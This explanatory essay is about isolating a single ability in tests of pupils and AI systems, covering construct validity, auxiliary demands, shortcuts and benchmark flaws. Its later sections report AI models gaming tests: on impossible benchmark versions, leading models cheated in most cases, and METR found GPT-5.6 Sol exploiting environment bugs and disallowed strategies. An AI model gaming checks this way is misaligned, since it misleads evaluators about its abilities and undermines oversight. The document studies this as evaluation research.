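# Isolating One Ability in an Evaluation

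## What it means to test one ability in isolation

Testing an ability in isolation means designing an evaluation whose result depends only on that ability. This is difficult for teachers, psychologists and people who evaluate AI systems because almost every task draws on more than one ability.

School arithmetic shows why it is hard to test one ability in isolation. In one story problem, 684 riders start a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupil has to work out how many finish. She needs to understand the story before she can subtract. If she reads the language of the test poorly and gives a wrong answer, her teacher cannot tell from the mark whether she failed to subtract or failed to understand what happened to the 248 riders.

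In *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of simplifying the English in mathematics items without changing the mathematics. According to Education Week (2010), the researchers randomly assigned pupils in each class to either the original or the simplified items. The simpler wording had the largest effect on pupils who were still learning English, a smaller effect on other pupils with weak results in English, and almost none on proficient readers. The language learners' marks on the original items must therefore have reflected their English as well as their mathematics.

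### Abilities, tasks and scores

An *ability* is a capacity that a subject carries from one task to another. Testers don't observe it directly but infer it from what the subject does. A *task* is a piece of work with a standard of success. An *environment* is the setting for that work, and consists of the rules, what the subject can perceive and do, and any other agents present. The *score* is the number that a scoring rule assigns to the performance. When several agents share an environment, the one being tested is the *evaluated agent*, and the others, which the tester puts there, are *background agents*.

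The *target ability* is the one the tester wants to measure. An *auxiliary demand* is anything else the subject must be able to do to succeed at the task. *Contamination* occurs when abilities other than the target affect the score.

Which abilities count as "other" depends on what the tester wants to claim. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. One of their examples is GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems like the one about the cyclists. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and because calculation errors could distort the result, they gave their model a calculator. Arithmetic, the target in the pupil's test, is therefore an auxiliary demand in GSM8K, and a reader couldn't tell this from the problems alone.

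### The isolation requirement

In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2018, first posted in 2014), Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo look for tests of social intelligence, which they define through an agent's performance in environments that contain other agents. They write that a test of an ability should take place in an environment that requires no other abilities, because otherwise nobody knows which part of the result comes from the ability under test.

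They concede that some contamination from other abilities is very difficult to avoid. When it can't be avoided, they accept a test if the other abilities play only a minor part or if the tester can assume that every subject has them.

The minor-part fallback holds for a task if even large differences in reading ability would barely change an arithmetic score. The taken-for-granted fallback depends on the population taking the test. A task may rely heavily on reading as long as every subject reads well enough, because a demand that all subjects meet cannot separate one from another. In the American study, the original wording barely lowered proficient readers' scores, so reading could be taken for granted for them but not for the language learners in the same classrooms.

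The cyclists come from a Dutch experiment. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language*, gave 444 pupils in grades three to six the same sums in two forms, once bare (684 − 248) and once as a story. The pupils did the two versions in separate booklets on different days, so that they would not recall the answer. Within each grade, they did equally well on both forms, although Hickendorff had expected the younger ones to find the stories harder.

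Hickendorff also found that non-verbal reasoning mattered more for the one-step stories than for the bare sums, so something about the stories still affected the scores. Average scores can be equal even when different pupils succeed on each kind of problem, and a tester who wants to take an ability for granted has to check for that as well. The result also does not hold for every story. In *Word problems*, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) reviewed the wider research and concluded that linguistic features with no direct connection to arithmetic contribute greatly to the difficulty of such problems.

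Assuming that the test-taker can meet a test's other demands is even riskier with AI systems, because testers judge what is easy by what is easy for people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a demand that is trivial for a human may not be for a language model. For example, a model can get the answer right but fail to put it in the required format. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a structured format, such as a particular data notation.

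### Specificity and generality

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo treat isolation as half of a larger requirement, that a measure should cover all of the ability it is named after and nothing else. *Specificity* is the degree to which a test measures only the target ability, and *generality* is the degree to which it covers all of that ability. The terms are easy to confuse because a definition that is "too general" in their sense includes other abilities and so lacks specificity, while one that is "too specific" lacks generality.

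Chess is their example of a test that lacks generality. A test that measured social intelligence by results against today's chess players would give a high score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which is useless for any other problem. They propose varying the environments and the background agents until no ready-made policy can do well in all of them. To address specificity, they add formal measures of how much an agent's actions and rewards depend on the other agents present.

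Generality and specificity conflict to some extent. Every environment a tester adds for generality brings its own auxiliary demands, while a test cut down to one clean task is highly specific but may leave out much of the ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give formulas for most of the properties they discuss, but not for validity. Validity concerns the match between a definition and an intuitive notion, and they do not think anyone can formalise that.

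### Construct validity

Psychologists had worked through much of this problem by the middle of the twentieth century. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss tests of qualities, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments, that have no independent measure to check the test against. They call such a quality a *construct*, meaning an attribute that psychologists postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Examining a test's *construct validity* means asking which constructs account for the differences in people's scores, and whether the intended one is among them.

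Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test of mathematical competence. If an observer watches the students at work and sees that many of them misread the question, a low score is no longer clear evidence of weak mathematics. A tester could also check for misreading with a *matched control*, a second task that has the same auxiliary demands but doesn't require the target ability. For the cycling problem, this might be the same story followed by a question about how many riders started. Cronbach and Meehl also mention a US Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. A single number is a poor summary of such a test, and an *ability profile*, which estimates each ability separately, would be better.

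Cronbach and Meehl also show how to estimate roughly how valid a test is, rather than only whether it is valid. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variance (the spread of scores across people) that they have in common. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If it correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then perhaps 0.60², or 36%, is relevant. The share of the variance that reflects creativity would lie between 36% and 84%. That interval is very wide, and they call even its lower end tentative, since the test and the laboratory problem might overlap in something other than creativity.

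*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It treats a model's capability as a construct and checks whether scores on benchmarks of the same capability correlate with each other (*convergent validity*) and whether the correlations also distinguish that capability from others (*discriminant validity*).

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) names two major threats to construct validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the test is too broad, so scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. These are older terms for failures of generality and specificity, respectively, and irrelevant variance that comes from other abilities is contamination. Messick thought that every assessment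 has both problems.

He then divides irrelevant variance by its direction. *Construct-irrelevant difficulty* pushes some people's scores too low. In his example, poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge because of the reading it requires. *Construct-irrelevant easiness* pushes scores too high, as when the wording of an item gives away the answer, or when a music student sight-reads a piece she has already practised. This easiness creates a *shortcut*, a way to succeed at a task without using the target ability. Word problems contain many shortcuts. Hickendorff suggests that experienced pupils may pick the operation from a cue such as "distributed", which signals division, and insert the numbers without really picturing the situation. This does little harm in a test of division, but it ruins an item meant to test whether pupils can turn a situation into mathematics.

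A contaminated test can therefore score one subject too low and another too high, and the average over the whole group may not reveal either error.

Messick admits that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas could seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had included both in a broader goal that they called "mathematical power". What counts as irrelevant also depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge has no reason to remove the reading. This is why Messick attaches validity to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* reports that linguistic and arithmetic difficulties in word problems interact, and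 concludes that they are not always fully separable. For example, whether the verb in a story fits the operation that the solver must perform involves both language and arithmetic.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between performance and competence, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. In Millière and Rathkopf's wording, which fits machines as well as people, *performance* is how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets some standard of success, and *competence* is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A score measures performance, but the tester usually wants to know about competence. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite competence because of panic.

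To test one ability in isolation, a tester tries to remove the task's demands on other abilities. For example, to test whether a language model grasps English grammar, a tester can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The tester can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two strings. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared methods of this kind, and according to Millière and Rathkopf, the direct comparison of probabilities often gave better results. Asking the model adds an auxiliary demand, because it must also be able to make explicit judgements about sentences.

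Millière and Rathkopf draw two conditions from this case. An auxiliary demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Experiments can test the first condition, but the second has to be settled by argument, and Messick's disputes arise again there.

A model can also fail to show an ability because it has too little computation, even when it lacks no other ability. Many models do better when they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that chose the wrong word to complete a sentence after a few internal processing steps and the right one after more. The tester controls how much computation the model gets, so it would be a mistake to count too little computation as a missing ability.

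The two authors complain that researchers use the distinction almost exclusively to explain away language models' successes and seldom to explain their failures. The complaint is fair, but "ideal conditions" is vague enough that someone could blame any failure on an auxiliary demand. That explanation is justified only if someone removes the demand and the failure goes away. Successes need the same scrutiny. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that high accuracy on a grammar benchmark does not establish competence where shallow heuristics could produce the same answers.

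### Random error and leaked items

Contamination affects scores consistently, whereas *random measurement error* varies by chance with the day and the particular questions. A pupil who reads poorly on Monday will also read poorly on Thursday, which is why Messick describes contamination as "excess reliable variance". Averaging over more questions reduces random error but not contamination.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's mathematics shows, perhaps unintentionally, that a test's error can be close to zero while the test measures the wrong thing. They write Υ for the true value of an ability, as the tester has defined it, and Υ̂ for the result of a test. The test error is the mean of (Υ̂ − Υ)² over repeated applications. It is the sum of a squared bias, which comes from sampling the exercises inappropriately, and a variance, which falls as the number of exercises grows. If the definition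 itself includes a foreign ability, that ability is part of Υ and cancels out of the difference, so it doesn't add to the test error.

*Leaked items*, a separate fault, are test questions, or close variants of them, that ended up in a model's training data. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "contamination" too. A leaked item does resemble Messick's irrelevant easiness, since the model may remember the answer instead of working it out. But the fault arises only when a particular model has been trained on particular questions, so new questions remove it, whereas new word problems would not help the pupil who reads the language poorly. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in performance on a new set of similar problems, which they take as a likely sign of leaks.

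Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions under which a benchmark score is a good estimate of a model's average error on further questions of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out leaks, and they must be drawn at random from a single population and be numerous enough to keep random error small. A benchmark can meet all three conditions and still have a score contaminated by auxiliary demands, because further questions of the same kind make the same demands. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that to draw conclusions about an ability, researchers need additional assumptions, which they must state and support with evidence.

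## How other required abilities change a score

When a test also requires other abilities, every score may fall by the same proportion, or a system that is weaker at the ability being tested may score higher than a stronger one. The outcome depends on how good each system is at the other abilities, and simple arithmetic is enough to work it out.

### The product of two abilities

Suppose a task requires two abilities, and a subject that fails on either one fails the task. Let *a* be the subject's chance of meeting the demand on the target ability and *b* its chance of meeting the auxiliary demand. If the two are independent, meaning that success on one makes success on the other neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing the task is their product:

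P(success) = a × b

Suppose players in a negotiation game must first read a long contract. The tester wants to measure negotiation, so reading is an auxiliary demand. System A negotiates well but reads badly, while System B is a mediocre negotiator that reads well.

| | Negotiation (a) | Reading (b) | Score (a × b) | Score if both had 0.95 on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.855 |
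| System B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

System B ranks first, although it is a much worse negotiator. If both systems had a reading ability of 0.95, the better negotiator would rank first, and each system's score would be close to its negotiating ability.

The reversal doesn't depend on assuming independence. If a system tends to misread the contracts it would negotiate badly, its chance of success is higher than the product, but it can't exceed the smaller of a and b. If it tends to misread the contracts it would negotiate well, its chance is lower than the product, but it can't fall below a + b − 1. System A's score must therefore lie between 0.40 and 0.50 and System B's between 0.50 and 0.60, so A can at best tie B.

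Two systems with opposite strengths can also get the same score. If a task requires two abilities and the score is the product of the success rates on each, a system with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.45, and so does a system with rates of 0.5 and 0.9. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) fits a model of several abilities to patterns of success and failure, and describes systems with similar overall performance but very different capability levels.

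Auxiliary demands seem to change the rankings of real language models too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared its own rankings of models with those from HELM, a public collection of evaluation results. The two sets of rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.25 on four benchmarks where models had to write an answer that matched a label exactly, compared with 0.74 on ten others (1 would mean identical rankings). The study's likely explanation is that HELM gave the models worked examples, which affected how they formatted their answers, while the study gave them none. This evidence is thin because the comparison covered only three models, so without ties, the rank correlation on any one benchmark can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

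### When an auxiliary demand is harmless

Under the product model, System A ranks above System B exactly when

a_A / a_B > b_B / b_A

In the example, A's advantage in negotiation is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, but B's advantage in reading is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so B wins.

If both systems read equally well, the right-hand side is 1 and the better negotiator always comes first, even if both read badly. If both scored 0.5 on reading, A would score 0.45 and B 0.30. The order is correct, but both scores are half what they should be, and the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.15, so the tester needs more games to detect it. A demand can therefore leave the ranking unchanged and still make the score a poor estimate of how good a system is.

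The score itself is accurate only if b is close to 1. If every subject has at least 0.95 on the auxiliary demand, no score is more than 5% below the subject's true target ability. The right-hand side also can't exceed 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so the test correctly ranks any two subjects whose target abilities differ by more than about 5% in relative terms. This quantifies the idea that a tester may take an ability for granted when every subject has it.

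The score also ranks two subjects correctly when the one that is better at the target is at least as good at everything else, but it can exaggerate the difference. If A had 0.9 on the target and 0.95 on reading, and B had 0.6 and 0.7, A would score 0.855 and B 0.42. A would look about twice as good as B, when it is really one and a half times as good at the target. Bean and colleagues warn of this pattern, noting that complex instructions can disproportionately reduce the performance of weaker models.

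A test with fewer auxiliary demands is not necessarily easier. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* points out that larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes the test's auxiliary demands even if the arithmetic stays the same. In the product model, larger numbers lower a and the wording lowers b.

The product is a first approximation, and a system can fall short of it even when it has both abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) builds composite tasks from independent subtasks. In one, an agent has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, and can only learn their heights by taking noisy measurements. The researchers test the subtasks separately, predict how well the agent would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities, and compare the prediction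 with its actual performance. An agent that measures well when asked to measure, but doesn't repeat its measurements when asked to build, will do worse than predicted. A tester who saw only the towers could easily conclude that the agent was bad at measuring.

### Many small demands

Even a 2% failure rate on another required ability can lower a score substantially if a task uses that ability many times. Suppose an agent must issue 20 precisely formatted commands, and a single malformed command ends the task. If it formats each one correctly 98% of the time, it formats all 20 correctly with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the target ability alone would give a score of 0.9, the measured score is then about 0.60.

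Small differences in reliability between systems also compound. A second system with a target ability of only 0.75, but 99% reliability on each of the 20 commands, would score about 0.61 and rank first. To get all 20 commands right 95% of the time, an agent would need to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to multi-step tasks in general. If a model completes each step with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p), which is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

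Sinha and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute over what language models lack when they fail at long puzzles. Some researchers had taken such failures as evidence that models cannot really reason. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models in one prominent study must have had the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before going wrong. In their view, the models failed at *execution*, or carrying out the plan.

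One study tested execution alone by giving each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until about turn 69.

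The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in the record of a model's earlier answers, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy fell somewhat as the text grew longer. The planted errors did not affect Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Thinking models could also do many more steps within a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, the next best model tested in 2025.

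The task is artificial, and the researchers say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But it shows how a long test of reasoning can end up measuring execution instead. If one model can execute five times as many steps as another, it may score much higher on long problems even if the two are equally good at working out what to do.

It is harder to say how small failures add up in realistic work. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a human needs for it, and summarises an agent's ability by its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Success would then decline exponentially with task length, and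 the time horizon would be a half-life. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% time horizon.

Ord has since dropped the constant rate and, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), concluded in 2026 that the rate of failure falls as a task goes on. The paper argues that results from many different tasks cannot establish this. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time at each step in half of the tasks and 1% of the time in the other half. At the first step, it fails in 3% of all tasks. After 50 steps, it has already failed at most of the difficult tasks, so the failure rate among those still running is only about 1.5%, although no task has become easier. The paper proposes running the same task repeatedly to find out whether the rate falls within a task or only because the difficult tasks drop out. Until someone does that for a given test,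 the tester can't use one overall failure rate to calculate how much the small demands have lowered an agent's score.

### What success and failure show

If a task requires the target ability, every success involves that ability. A subject's score is then a lower bound on its target ability, whether or not that ability is independent of the others the task requires. This reasoning is behind a common view in AI safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that when a system completes a task that requires certain capabilities, this "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities".

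A failure is much harder to interpret. System A, the good negotiator that reads badly, fails 55% of its games but fails at negotiation in only 10% of all games, so negotiation accounts for only about 18% of its failures (0.10 / 0.55). For System B, the figure is about 87% (0.40 / 0.46). A tester who treats each failure as a failure to negotiate would be right about most of B's failures but wrong about most of A's, and couldn't discover this from the scores alone.

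Failures are also hard to compare between people and models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. The two groups then face different auxiliary demands even though the items are identical.

Success has limits as evidence too. A single success may be luck. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, which says that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The success must also not be a coincidence, which excludes memorised answers and tricks. Success sets a lower bound on ability only for tasks of the same kind. A system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably answer a similar share of other questions from that set, but that share may not hold for real-world tasks, which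 aren't drawn from it.

### How shortcuts reverse the inference

The lower bound disappears once a subject can succeed without the target ability. Suppose a shortcut works with probability g whenever the subject would otherwise have failed. The chance of success becomes

P(success) = ab + (1 − ab)g

Suppose g is 0.2 and the auxiliary demands are so light that b is 1. A system with a target ability of 0.9 now scores 0.92, and nearly all of its successes are genuine. A system with a target ability of 0.1 scores 0.28, almost three times its real ability, and nearly two thirds of its successes come from the shortcut. The shortcut therefore makes a success by the weak system poor evidence of the target ability. A failure is now clear evidence that the ability was missing, because the task has no irrelevant difficulty that could have caused it instead.

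In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) combine both conditions into one requirement called *task validity*: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. A task violates this requirement if a shortcut lets agents without the capability solve it, or if it is impossible even for agents that have the capability. They checked ten popular benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) and found that seven violated task validity.

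τ-bench, one of the ten benchmarks, includes airline customer-service tasks. In 38% of these, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts the task as a success if the agent leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% without knowing any ticket rules. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35%.

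OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, relied on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues checked, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which made one leading agent's score 28 percentage points too low.

One suggested check is to compare results on easy and difficult tasks. If agents consistently fail at tasks that should be easy, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only at the difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. Testers can also make tasks impossible on purpose, so that an agent can pass only by cheating and its score directly estimates how often it takes shortcuts. In 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, described how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and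 more capable models generally cheated more often, so testers can't expect the problem to fade as models improve.

### One model with three time horizons

The formula for shortcuts assumes that a subject uses one only when it would otherwise have failed. But a system may cheat on a task it could have done properly, and the tester then has to decide how to score that run. METR (2026) had to make this decision in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

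According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
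| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in every row. Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time, so the estimate is too low if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved every task. Discarding them assumes the remaining runs are representative. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs to more than a year.

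Even 11.3 hours isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

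The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. If testers count shortcuts as successes, they effectively penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions, as NIST points out. If they count shortcuts as failures, they lower the score of a model that could have done the work but took a shortcut instead. That penalty may be sensible, but the score then partly reflects whether the model follows rules, not just how well it can write software. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

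### How common the problem is

The broadest evidence comes from a review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed these and kept 445. For each article, the experts answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored those tasks and what they claimed.

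The answers involve a good deal of judgement. Two experts independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The review contains no count of benchmarks that mix in other tasks. The closest figure is the 61.2% of benchmarks that define what they measure as a composite of several abilities. For example, one benchmark of "agentic capabilities" requires several abilities, including recognising what a user intends and producing structured output. Requiring several abilities isn't necessarily contamination, because an ability included in the definition is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. But readers can't tell from a single composite score which part went wrong. According to the reviewers, 261 benchmarks measured the parts separately and 46 did not. These figures are rough, because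 agreement on whether a benchmark was composite at all was only 0.378.

Answer formats are a more direct sign of auxiliary demands. About a fifth of benchmarks require structured output for at least some answers, and 81.3% score at least partly by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. The review doesn't establish how often this happens or how much it lowers scores.

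*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) estimated how much each of several abilities contributed to the results of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every benchmark it examined drew on a mixture of abilities. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, depended most on inductive reasoning but also on deductive, spatial, quantitative and analogical reasoning. MBPP, a set of programming problems, drew on nearly every ability in the analysis. The study also found that some abilities can act as distractors on tightly constrained reasoning tasks. The product model cannot represent this, because in it more of an ability can only help. These profiles describe a single model, so another might solve the same problems with a different mixture.

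Bean and colleagues advise testers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". Their checklist for benchmark makers includes controlling for unrelated tasks, assessing how much the required format affects performance, and verifying that any software used to extract answers is accurate and unbiased.

When a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, they recommend testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. When it requires a strict format, they suggest testing formatting separately and letting the model try again. They would also examine the errors to see whether failures correlate with something other than the target ability. For GSM8K, whose makers gave their own model a calculator, they would change the benchmark so that models answer with a mathematical expression and the scoring program evaluates it. Every model would then get the same help with arithmetic.

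## Removing or supplying the other abilities

The most direct way to deal with an auxiliary demand is to remove it from the task or have something in the environment meet it. For example, a tester can simplify the English in a mathematics item to make it easier to read, or provide a calculator for the arithmetic in GSM8K. Both changes are meant to make the score depend more on the target ability.

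Each kind of change can cause a problem of its own:

| Auxiliary demand | Change to the task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficult text | Simpler wording | The new wording gives away the answer |
| Answering in a strict format | A choice of answers | Subjects can guess |
| Remembering earlier events | A notepad or a running record | A well-organised record contains part of the solution |
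| Arithmetic | A calculator | Subjects have to know how to operate it |
| Seeing an image | A description in text | The text points to the detail that matters, or makes the layout harder to follow |

### One demand at a time

The tester first lists everything a subject must do to complete the task. The instructions show some of these demands, and failed attempts often reveal others. In the negotiation game with the long contract, the list might include reading the contract, remembering earlier offers, working out what an offer is worth and replying in the required format.

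The next step is to make a version of the game that removes one of these demands and changes nothing else. To remove most of the reading, the tester could replace the contract with a short, accurate summary. The same systems then play both versions against the same opponents. If the summary removed the reading demand completely, System A, which negotiates well but reads badly, would rise from 0.45 to 0.90 and System B from 0.54 to 0.60, so the better negotiator would now rank first.

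Removing several demands at once might raise the scores just as much, but the tester wouldn't know which removal had helped. When demands are removed one at a time, the gains in percentage points can be misleading. Suppose a system has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at the target ability and a 0.5 chance of meeting each of two auxiliary demands, all independent. It scores 0.2 on the full task, 0.4 without one of the demands and 0.8 without either. The first removal adds 20 percentage points and the second adds 40, although the two demands are equally difficult. The ratios are more informative here, since each removal doubles the score.

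If removing a demand doesn't change the score, the demand may have been harmless, or another demand may still be blocking the subject. For example, a system that always gets the format wrong will score zero however simple the contract is. Testing every combination of demands would show which explanation is right, but four demands already make 16 versions of the game. It takes fewer versions to remove each demand separately from the full task, and then add each one separately to a version that has none of them.

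The tester also needs enough attempts to see a difference. Five wins in ten games give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the true success rate.

### The demand gap in small models

Developmental psychologists have long used this method. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. In 2024, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* applied the same reasoning to AI and tested whether auxiliary demands reduce weak models' performance more than strong models'.

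Hu and Frank compared two pairs of formats. In the first pair, the model had to either produce an answer (high demand) or choose one from a fixed set (low demand). To determine its choice, the researchers checked which option the model gave the highest probability. They used this pair on number patterns, which test reasoning by analogy, and on trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 may seem right at first.

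In the second pair, the high-demand method was asking the model about a text, and the low-demand method was measuring the probabilities it assigns. The researchers used both methods to test grammar, as in the "every child has studied" example, and prediction of the last word of a passage.

They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each model, they calculated the *demand gap*, the difference between its results in the low-demand and high-demand formats. On three of the four tasks, this was a difference in log odds, where the odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For word prediction, it was a difference in log probability.

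The low-demand formats generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions. The gap hardly changed with size for the Pythia family on the first pair of formats, or for the Pythia and OLMo families on grammar. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the low-demand formats.

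Guessing could account for part of the first result. The trick questions offered two answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about half right when choosing an answer and almost none when producing one. Weak models would show a large gap between the formats even if the harder format hid none of their ability. The language tasks are better evidence. In the grammar task, a guesser would be right half the time in either format, and word prediction compares probabilities, which involves no guessing. The grammar result only just reached significance (p = 0.046), so word prediction is the most convincing of the four.

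These were small models without any training in following instructions, and newer models probably have less trouble with formatting and reading the question. But testers now give them much longer tasks, and the arguments are now about memory, output length and accurately executing hundreds of steps.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the reasoning of leading models broke down on puzzles above a certain size. They chose puzzles because they could enlarge them without changing the rules, and because a program could check every move.

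"The Illusion of Thinking" used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

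The main comparison was between reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode and DeepSeek-R1, and their ordinary counterparts. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond some size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Just before the collapse, they started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

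Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. He made three main points.

The first concerned the length of the answers. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could therefore write out solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks, whatever its reasoning ability. He also quoted output from a model that had stopped early "to avoid making this too long".

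The second was a plain error in River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted every failure in those cases against the models.

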